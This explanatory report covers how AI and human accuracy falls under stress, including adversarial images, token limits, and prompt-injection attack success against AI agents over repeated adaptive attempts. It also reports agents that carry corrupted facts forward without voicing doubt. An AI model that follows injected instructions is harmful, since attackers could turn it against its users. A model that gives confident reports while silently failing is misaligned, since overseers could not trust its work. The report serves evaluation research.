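AI models have improved greatly on these problems since 2024. For its time-horizon work, METR counted a score as a pass if it reached the average score of experts who had spent seven to nine hours. In METR's published runs, as listed on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, the pass rate was 1% for o1-preview, 9% for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

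Other strong models did much worse than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 passed only 35% of the time, although its 50% time horizon in Zhao's refit was longer than Opus 4.6's. The testing setup also seems to matter. Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of the time in METR's runs, but Google DeepMind tested it in a mode that lets the model reason for longer and reports an average of 1.04 on a scale adjusted to human performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in Google DeepMind's tests, which used the same mode.

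None of these later results shows how scores change with the time budget. Opus 4.6 nearly always beat the average eight-hour expert, so the old crossover just short of eight hours probably no longer applies to it. Whether the best of four experts would still beat the best of four runs by Opus 4.6 is unknown.

There is some evidence that agents still gain little from long time budgets. *ResearchGym* (2026), another test of AI research, found that agents made most of their progress early and typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, they spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. These results are from February 2026 and may already be outdated.

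### Cutting the token budget

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so a token limit can cut them off. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, measured this effect in six models on four sets of mathematics problems. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers, with token limits in thousands.

| Model | No effective limit | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
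|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 92.2 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 21.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 31.1 | 6.9 |
| Hunyuan3 | 89.6 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 46.3 | 35.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 89.4 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 42.8 | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| GLM-Air | 89.0 | 71.7 | 49.6 | 28.3 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Step-Flash | 87.3 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 40.9 | 25.8 |

A leaderboard would rank Qwen-3.6-Plus first and Step-Flash last. But at a limit of 1,000 tokens, Step-Flash does better than Qwen-3.6-Plus, which solves almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash is the best choice at moderate limits, but Step-Flash overtakes it as the limit drops from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens. These crossovers are unusually clear because every column uses the same problems and the gaps are large.

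How much a model loses has more to do with the length of its answers than with its mathematical skill. The researchers let each model write as much as it liked, then marked an answer wrong if it exceeded the limit. Each figure is the share of problems that the model solved within that many tokens, without knowing there was a limit. Zeng and colleagues conclude that concise models hold up better. This is roughly true at 16,000 tokens, where Gemini 3 Flash, which averages about 4,800 tokens per answer, does best and Qwen-3.6-Plus, which averages about 18,100, does worst. But Step-Flash averages about 13,900 and does best at the tightest limits. Its average combines very short answers to easier problems with very long answers to hard ones.

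The comparison also gives each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of time. A buyer with a ten-second deadline would need to know how many tokens each model writes per second, because a fast, wordy model could beat a slow, concise one.

Simpler models can avoid losing accuracy when time is short. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72% when it could write freely, using about 6,000 tokens per answer, and 53% when limited to 1,024 tokens. The ordinary Phi-4, which doesn't reason at length, scored 79% with fewer than 400 tokens on average, so the reasoning model had both a lower peak score and a steeper decline.

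A model that knew about the limit might do better by being brief, as a person would, but the evidence is mixed. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a game in which several models wrote less as time ran out. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school arithmetic problems when the instructions asked for 256, and 735 when they asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was the same for every requested budget, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model never worked within the tightest limit. As with Golsefid's altered arithmetic problems, the curve has to plot accuracy against the measured stress level (here, tokens used) rather than the requested one.

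None of these token-budget studies tested people, so they can't show whether people or reasoning models lose more under matched time pressure. A fair test would first have to define "matched". Suppose a person needs ten minutes for a problem and a model needs one. A five-minute deadline halves the person's time but still gives the model more than it needs, so the person will almost certainly lose more. Giving each of them half the time they normally need would put them under equal pressure, and either could lose more.

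## How does accuracy fall under deliberate attack?

Unlike random noise, which doesn't depend on the network being tested, an attacker studies the network and searches for a small change to a picture that makes it fail. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. The stress level here is the limit on how much the attacker may change the picture, and the degradation curve plots accuracy under the worst change within each limit.

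Random tests can miss failures that an attacker would find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails, but a deliberate search could tell them apart. If a capable attacker can't make a system fail, random inputs probably won't either.

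Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that resistance to attack is not a valid measure of resistance to accidents. Suppose one tiny error in a sensor reading would flip a prediction, but almost no other error would, large or small. An attacker would find that error quickly, while a faulty sensor might never produce it. Now suppose a second prediction survives every small error but flips under half of all medium ones. It is safer than the first against an attacker limited to small changes, but less safe with a faulty sensor.

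Attackers also choose the stress level. A buyer worried about noise can ask how often each level occurs, but an attacker will use the most damaging level available, so average accuracy across levels is of little use.

### The robustness curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define the curve as the error rate at each permitted size of change, ε:

r(ε) = P(some z′ with d(z, z′) ≤ ε has f(z′) ≠ y)

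Here z is the original item, y is its correct label, z′ is an altered version, d measures the distance between the two versions, and f is the classifier. At ε = 0, r(ε) is the ordinary error rate. Accuracy under attack is 1 − r(ε).

The error rate r(ε) is the share of items whose nearest error lies within a distance ε, so it can never fall as the limit ε grows. The curve is steep wherever many items have their nearest error at about the same distance. The error rate reaches 50% at the median distance to the nearest error.

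### What a single size hides

Few researchers measure accuracy across the full range of attack sizes. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Twelve gave results for a single attack size, and only five considered different sizes extensively.

Fixing one size of change has practical advantages. A ranking needs a single number, and researchers have to rerun many attacks for every new size. Other researchers can also test a claim that a model withstands changes up to a stated size. But Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the sizes that have become standard.

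The figures below give the accuracy under attack of five small networks tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. Each limit is the most that an attacker may change any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training method | Limit 1 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (practice on attacked pictures) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
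| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin for several distance measures | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a limit of 1 and fourth at a limit of 8. It loses 2.9 logits between those limits, compared with 1.3 for robust loss. Four of the ten pairs of networks change order between the smallest and largest limits, though two of those changes depend on a one-point gap at one end. The full curves also cross in several places, but Risse and colleagues do not report how many times.

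Training a network to withstand changes up to a certain size can also change the slope of its accuracy curve near that size. Networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing to withstand changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness range had curves that changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have pushed their errors just past that limit. If so, the networks would score well in a test at 0.1, and the errors would appear only in a test with slightly larger changes.

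A pixel change of the same size can be mild for one kind of picture and extreme for another. Turning one handwritten digit in the MNIST collection into another with a different label requires changing at least one pixel by 0.88 of the full range, while some pairs of traffic signs with different labels differ by at most 0.07 at any pixel. Risse and colleagues consider robustness to changes of 0.3 a reasonable goal for the digits but an impossible one for the signs.

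### Curves that cross again and again

Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two finite sets of attack sizes with no size in common, there are some data and two classifiers such that the first classifier makes fewer errors at every size in the first set and the second makes fewer at every size in the second set.

The construction needs only a straight line, with the first classifier's boundary at 0 and the second's at 10. Each outputs "no" to the left of its boundary and "yes" to the right. Four "no" items lie to the left of 0, two of them 1.5 away and two 3.5 away. Three "yes" items lie to the right of 10, one of them 0.5 away and two 2.5 away. Both classifiers get all seven right. An attacker who can move items a short way can push the "no" items over the first boundary and the "yes" items over the second, but can't move either kind far enough to cross the other boundary.

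| Permitted move | First classifier's errors | Second classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

The lead changes at every step, and more groups of items at suitable distances would add more changes. The proof uses data constructed to make this happen, so it doesn't show how often real curves cross.

A few measurements can still sometimes show which network is more accurate across a range of limits, because accuracy never rises as the limit grows. In the CIFAR-10 results, the robust-loss network scores 43% at a limit of 4 and the standard network scores 40% at a limit of 1, so the robust-loss network must be ahead at every limit from 1 to 4. It also scores 27% at a limit of 8, against the standard network's 1% at 4, so it stays ahead up to 8.

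### Changing the distance measure

The CIFAR-10 limits cap the change to each colour value separately. Another common measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When this distance is capped, an attacker who changes more pixels has to change each of them less.

Unlike relabelling noise levels, switching distance measures changes which altered pictures the attacker may use at each level. A crossing can then vanish, as Risse and colleagues show with two simple classifiers. A version with numbers goes like this:

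- Classifier P looks at one pixel. Half of its items need a change of 1 in that pixel to cause an error, and the other half need a change of 3.
- Classifier Q adds up four other pixels. Every item needs a total change of 4, which costs the attacker least as a change of 1 in each pixel. The straight-line distance is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2.

If the limit applies to straight-line distance, Q is better between 1 and 2 and P is better between 2 and 3, so the curves cross at 2. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, Q fails on everything from 1 onwards, while P fails on only half its items until 3. P is never worse in this case, so the curves don't cross.

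Göpfert and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, changing the distance measure only stretches or squeezes the curve. P and Q are both linear, but Q's curve shrinks by half while P's stays the same. For more complicated classifiers, changing the measure can also change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, the error rate jumps from zero to 100% at a single attack size under straight-line distance but climbs in steps under two other measures.

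This also affects real networks. Two of the networks that Risse and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 swap ranks when the attack limit changes from 2 per colour value to a straight-line distance of 0.1. Both limits are typical in published work.

### Why a measured curve is an upper bound

The curve is defined by the worst possible change, but a tester can report only the worst change found. A model may classify a picture correctly under every attack in the test and still misclassify it under one that nobody tried. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower the measured figure. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown that most papers proposing defences were wrong. If a defence first scores 99% and a later attack cuts that to 80%, they want everyone to quote 80% from then on.

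A weak attack also makes the measured slope gentler than the true one. Suppose a system's true accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the limit grows, but the attack finds only half of the failures. Measured accuracy then falls from 95% to 55%, a drop of 40 points instead of 80.

The curve itself can reveal a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Attacks should succeed more often as the limit grows. If success ever falls, the attack is probably flawed.
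- With no limit at all, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else. An attack that finds half the failures would level off at 50%.
- If the attacker can change every pixel by half the brightness range, any picture can become plain grey, so no system can do better than guessing.
- Doubling the length of the search should not raise the success rate. If it does, the search was too short.
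- An attacker who knows everything about the system should do at least as well as one who knows little.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a useless defence could still pass all of these checks. Comparing two systems is even harder, since an attack may work better against one of them and produce a false crossover. Carlini and colleagues advise using several different attacks and counting an item as a failure if any attack succeeds.

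Mathematical proofs can set a lower bound on the curve. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change up to a certain size causes an error on a given set of items. If one system's proved accuracy is higher than another's measured accuracy under attack, the first system is certainly better on those items. In 2019 such proofs covered only small changes on ImageNet.

### People and altered pictures

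Researchers can't search a person's brain for the alteration that would mislead it most, so they have shown people pictures altered to fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people, who saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The alterations changed each pixel by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. As a control, the researchers also showed pictures with the same alteration flipped upside down, which adds about as much noise but has almost no effect on networks.

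Of the 35 people who sorted pictures of cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the flipped controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that, across all the pictures, the alterations raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the controls. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to design them.

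The alterations also steered people towards particular answers. In one condition, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, someone might see an aeroplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the targeted answer more often than chance.

With no time limit, people generally still recognized the right object. Veerabadran and colleagues did find a higher error rate on altered images of cats and dogs (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%), but the alterations may simply have hidden useful details.

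Three further experiments, each with about 390 people, used much smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels. People looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Their bias towards the network's answer grew with the size of the change. In one experiment, people agreed with a 2-level alteration 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, while a network that the attack had not been designed for agreed 85.3% of the time. These results measure bias rather than accuracy. When people had to classify an altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

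There is some doubt about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that their agreement on labels for these images fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Choosing between two subtly altered photographs is a different task, so the results don't directly conflict.

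The upper-bound problem applies to people too. All of these attacks were aimed at networks, and an attack aimed at people might do much more damage. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with plenty of time are really more robust or are vulnerable to changes that nobody knows how to find. The human curve is clearly flatter for attacks aimed at networks, but we don't know how steep it would be for the worst change within the same limit.

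### Language models and repeated attempts

Text has no obvious equivalent of pixel levels, so some tests of language models measure stress by the number of attack attempts. Much of this work concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The agent fails if it follows them.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three points on such a curve, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some attacks or situations are much more dangerous for the model than others, like the mix of fragile and sturdy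 tasks in the time-horizon example. The single-attempt figure therefore understates the danger from a persistent attacker, though treating attempts as independent would exaggerate it.

The same model can have very different curves in different settings. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers got through 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A company that uses the model only for programming would learn little from the graphical interface results.

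The success rate per attempt also depends on the attacker's skill. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Both rates are higher than the zero for the earlier Opus 4.6, but the attacker in the Opus 4.8 test adapted to the model and may have been stronger.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, shows how much more often attacks succeed when they adapt to the agent. It tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed attack and then with up to 64 attempts, revised in response to what the agent did. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the 64-attempt results by whether the attacker wanted to change the agent's answer or make the agent change something in an application.

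| Model | Fixed attack | Up to 64 attempts | Changed answer | Changed application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 FL | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

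A tester who used only the fixed attack would find that every model resisted at least 96% of the time, and would probably conclude that all seven were safe. Kimi K2 would look more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5. But when attackers get 64 attempts, they succeed against Kimi K2 three times as often as against Sonnet 5, so the two models' curves cross. The gap is even wider for attacks that change something in an application, which could include the attacks a company fears most.

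Newer models have resisted prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on that benchmark.

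In Anthropic's own browser software, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, and a stronger attacker could raise it further.

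## How do AI agents cope with missing, irrelevant or false information?

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but an agent can also go wrong because a customer forgot to mention a date, an old policy is still on file or a tool's manual is out of date. Testers imitate such faults by altering tasks, then compare the results with those for the unaltered versions. As with unfamiliar material, there is no natural scale for how severe these faults are, because nobody knows whether an outdated policy is harder for an agent to handle than a missing date.

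### AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters one of four inputs to an agent: the user's request, the procedure to follow, the notes carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. Each alteration removes something useful, adds something irrelevant or puts in something false, which gives 12 kinds of alteration. In a programming task, for example, an alteration might drop an error message from the notes, leave an obsolete review procedure beside the current one, or give a search tool the wrong name.

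The study used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which tests work across everyday software. Ten models attempted each task once as written and once with each alteration, for 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark. If an alteration removed a necessary fact, the agent could ask a simulated user for it. A separate language model checked that every altered task kept its goal and was still solvable.

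| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
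| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

Every model did worse on altered tasks. This part of the result is well supported, because *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) also reports substantial losses for all 19 models tested with seven kinds of awkward user behaviour.

Some models lost far more points than others when tasks were altered. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked first on clean tasks but seventh on altered ones, where GPT-5.6-Sol took first place after losing only about 5 points. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max tied on clean tasks, but Qwen lost 28 points on altered ones and Hunyuan lost 10.

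On Toolathlon, by contrast, no model overtook another that had scored higher on clean tasks. The rank correlation between clean and altered scores is 0.98 on Toolathlon and 0.65 on APEX-Agents. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated. Much of the reshuffling on APEX-Agents comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the correlation rises to 0.88 when that model is excluded.

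A model's robustness on one benchmark did not predict its robustness on the other. The correlation between the two benchmarks' rankings of models by relative drop was only about 0.05. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop on APEX-Agents, but it also had the lowest clean score, so it had fewer points to lose.

General capability was also a weak predictor of the relative drops. Xu and colleagues compared the drops with an index of overall ability published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. More capable models tended to have smaller drops, but with only ten models the trend could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet their relative drops on APEX-Agents were 4% and 47%.

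### How much of this could be chance?

Each of the 25 clean tasks is worth 4 points, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol on those tasks was less than one task. If the tasks are treated as independent passes and failures, that lead has a 95% margin of error of about ±19 points, though APEX-Agents gives partial credit, which would narrow the margin somewhat. DeepSeek may therefore never have been ahead, in which case the two curves need not cross.

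The evidence for DeepSeek's 41-point drop is stronger than the evidence for a difference between Hunyuan and Qwen. DeepSeek's 300 altered runs come from the same 25 tasks, so they are not 300 independent results. But even if the 12 altered runs of each task counted as a single result, the margin on the drop would be only about ±23 points. The 18-point gap between Hunyuan and Qwen on altered tasks has a margin of ±8 points if all the runs are treated as independent, and ±27 if each task counts once. The two models tied exactly on clean tasks, but there could easily be a real difference between them there too.

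The design may also have favoured some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped to design the alterations and was then tested on them. Every model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which may suit OpenAI's own models best. The study used only the 25 of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which all runs finished within the computing budget, so they may not be typical.

A clean score and an altered score would give only a drop, not a slope, even if both were measured perfectly. The altered score averages 12 different faults, so it has no single stress level and can't show whether an agent copes with one wrong fact but fails with three. The average also gives every fault equal weight. Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, faulty procedures and irrelevant material did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm on Toolathlon.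 A company whose customers leave out details would need different weights from a company with cluttered files.

### Failures that agents did not notice

To find out why agents failed, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean version. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in two it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The agent never suspected that its instructions, notes or tools were faulty. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

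In another example, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The right method was to subtract the multiple paid for the target (4.5) from the buyer's multiple (17.1), then multiply the difference by the target's earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. The alteration removed the buyer's multiple from the notes, though it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, when it could have searched the deck or asked the user.

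These examples show how an agent can fail, but not how often a lack of awareness is the cause. The audit left out the altered tasks that DeepSeek solved. Awareness matters a great deal if the agent often noticed the fault in those runs and recovered, but it may matter little if the agent missed the fault just as often as in the failed runs.

The audit also explains little of DeepSeek's 41-point drop on APEX-Agents. Xu and colleagues describe the 30 runs as all the cases of this kind, 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents. The 20 fit the drop on Toolathlon, but the drop on APEX-Agents, over 300 runs, is equivalent to about 123 lost successes. Either most of the loss came from answers that still earned partial credit, or the audit missed many failures.

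### What recovery costs

An agent can also succeed on an altered task but use far more computation, which raises a company's bill but doesn't show in the success rate. For Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs on altered tasks used 73% more tokens on average than successful clean runs, and successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Median token use hardly changed. A small number of very long runs caused the increase, and in some of them the agent was stuck in a loop, guessing how a tool worked.

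Agents used the most resources per success when tool descriptions were false. False descriptions also seemed to do more damage than larger changes. Success fell by 21 percentage points when a tool's description was wrong, but by only 5 when the tool was missing. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is obvious, while a misdescribed one still runs and gives no warning. This is plausible, but there were only 19 runs of each kind, so the drops represent net losses of four successes and one success.

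### Adding faults one at a time

Wan, Xu and Zhao (2026) came closer to measuring a curve in *EA-Bench*. They tested nine models on office tasks in which one to four facts were missing or in conflict. These are the pass rates of three models on the easier tasks, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Nothing missing (33) | One fact missing (23) | Two missing (9) | Three missing (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
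| Kimi K3 | 100% | 78% | 56% | 46% |
| OpenAI's Astra | 88% | 83% | 78% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 52% | 56% | 62% |

Kimi K3 appears to score higher than Astra with no facts missing but lower with one missing. The evidence for this is thin, since Astra passed only one more task than Kimi K3 with one fact missing. The tasks also differ with the number of missing facts, which may be why GPT-5.5 seems to improve as more facts are removed. Still, Kimi K3 fell steeply here but lost one point on APEX-Agents, so a small drop on one benchmark is a poor basis for calling a model robust.

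Comparing each altered task with its own unaltered version keeps differences between tasks from affecting the result. In this comparison, missing facts lowered the nine models' scores by 19 points on average, and conflicting facts lowered them by 15. Irrelevant material made no clear difference, although it was among the most damaging alterations on APEX-Agents. "Irrelevant" may have different meanings in the two studies. Wan and colleagues kept the correct facts authoritative, whereas *AgentPerturb* includes an obsolete procedure placed beside the current one, which is close to a contradiction.

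Pass rates also include correct guesses. In 22.7% of successes on altered easy tasks, the agent had not obtained all the information the answer depended on. With one fact missing, Kimi K3 passed 78% of tasks but only 52% without guessing, while Astra passed 83% with no guesses. Agents that failed had usually asked for fewer facts than the task required.

The harder tasks show a floor effect. Even with complete information, eight of the nine models scored below 18 out of 100, and removing facts made no clear difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero in every condition, so its curve was flat.

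Asking for a missing fact is a different skill from avoiding harm without it. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withheld facts showing that an action was prohibited. All ten models took fewer unsafe actions when they could look up the missing facts, but they differed in whether they did so and whether they then acted correctly. An agent that refuses to act whenever a fact is missing would be safe but not very useful.

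### Several kinds of stress at once

Real jobs often combine faults. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* therefore replaces the curve with a surface, R(k, ε, λ), which gives the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task when the tester rewords the instructions with strength ε and makes tools fail at rate λ. An agent might cope with rewording and tool faults separately but fail when they occur together, which only a combined test would reveal.

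Gupta's test measured only a small part of the surface, covering 20 tasks, three levels of rewording, two rates of tool faults and two runs. In its headline result, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 84.0% under rewording and faults together, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The first matches 155 successes in 160 single runs, half of which already included tool faults, while the second is presented as the share of tasks solved on both runs. An agent that succeeds just under 92% of the time on each run would succeed on both runs 84% of the time, so the stricter count could account for much of the drop.

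Other differences are small too. When Gupta tested faults separately, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 with limits on how often they could call a tool. Agents that reviewed their own mistakes recovered from 67% of faults, while simpler agents recovered from 81%, but with about 50 faults for each type of agent, this gap could be due to chance. None of this supports the paper's claim that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%.

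The tool-fault test by Rabanser and colleagues was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In their published outline of the software, the program that creates a fault retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so all three fail about 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Only about 2% of calls would then reach the agent as failures, which could explain why most models scored near the maximum. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) sets the failure rate more directly, rejecting 0%, 10% or 30% of tool calls at random.

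### Does reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent can predict its own failures) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm results). Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They found slow progress overall, but it varied widely between aspects of reliability. Recent models break fewer rules and are better *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. There has been little improvement in consistency or in *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks they solve than to the ones they fail. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a manager can't use its confidence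 to choose which answers to check. On the customer-service tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures. This fits the failed runs in *AgentPerturb*, where the agent almost never expressed doubt.

Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks but hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended web research. Rewording the instructions did little harm to most leading models in customer service, where few actions are possible, but caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. A slight misreading there can send an agent on a different search and affect every later step. The newest models in the study date from May 2026, so later ones may do better.

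Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that the two need to be measured separately as long as agents make mistakes. The two DeepSeek models' results on APEX-Agents support this. Their scores were 4 points apart on the clean tasks and 33 points apart on the altered ones.

None of these studies reports testing people on the same altered tasks. People score above 90% on GAIA, but with the original wording and working tools. The experts in *EA-Bench* judged whether the alterations were realistic but did not attempt the tasks. It is therefore unknown whether agents' scores fall more than people's when information is missing or false.

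## How firmly can a crossover point be known?

Two logistic degradation curves cross where their logits are equal:

αA − βA·x = αB − βB·x

Solving for x gives the crossover point:

x* = (αA − αB) / (βA − βB)

For the hypothetical systems A and B, the crossover point is (3.0 − 2.0)/(0.8 − 0.4), or 2.5. The numerator is A's lead at zero stress, in logits, and the denominator is the difference between the slopes. With real systems, both are estimates. When the slopes are similar, the denominator is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error.

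Suppose A's lead is exactly 1 logit, but the tester may misjudge the slope difference by up to 0.05. If the true difference is 0.4, the estimated crossing falls between 2.2 and 2.9. If it is 0.1, the true crossing is at 10 and the estimate could fall between 6.7 and 20. If it is 0.04, the estimate could be any value above about 11, or a negative value of −100 or lower, which would mean that A is ahead at every stress level.

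A ratio like this also has no mean or variance if its denominator is normally distributed, as Franz (2007) points out in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists. In the worst case, where the numerator and denominator are both pure noise around zero, the average of a thousand independent estimates is no more informative than one of them. Averaging the crossovers from many small tests is therefore a poor substitute for one large test.

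### Fieller's interval

The classic way to put error bars on a ratio is a method that Fieller published in 1940. Write a for A's lead at zero stress and δ for the slope difference. At any stress level x, the gap between the two fitted curves is a − δx. The 95% interval for the crossing contains every x at which that gap is small enough to be sampling error:

(a − δx)² ≤ 1.96² × [Var(a) − 2x·Cov(a, δ) + x²·Var(δ)]

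The expression in square brackets is the variance of the gap. It includes the covariance because errors in height and slope tend to be correlated. A curve fitted too high at zero stress usually comes out too steep as well.

Suppose a tester runs A and B on independent items at six levels, from x = 0 to x = 5, and the fitted curves happen to match the true ones. The interval then depends on the number of items.

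| Items per level for each system | 95% interval for the crossing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| 20 | everything except 4.8 to 37 |
| 10 | every possible value |

The last two rows are correct, though they look like mistakes. With 20 items per level, the slope difference is 0.4 ± 0.41, so it could be zero. Parallel curves never cross, and nearly parallel ones can cross arbitrarily far away in either direction. Franz shows that the interval is unbounded whenever the denominator (here, the slope difference) does not differ significantly from zero.

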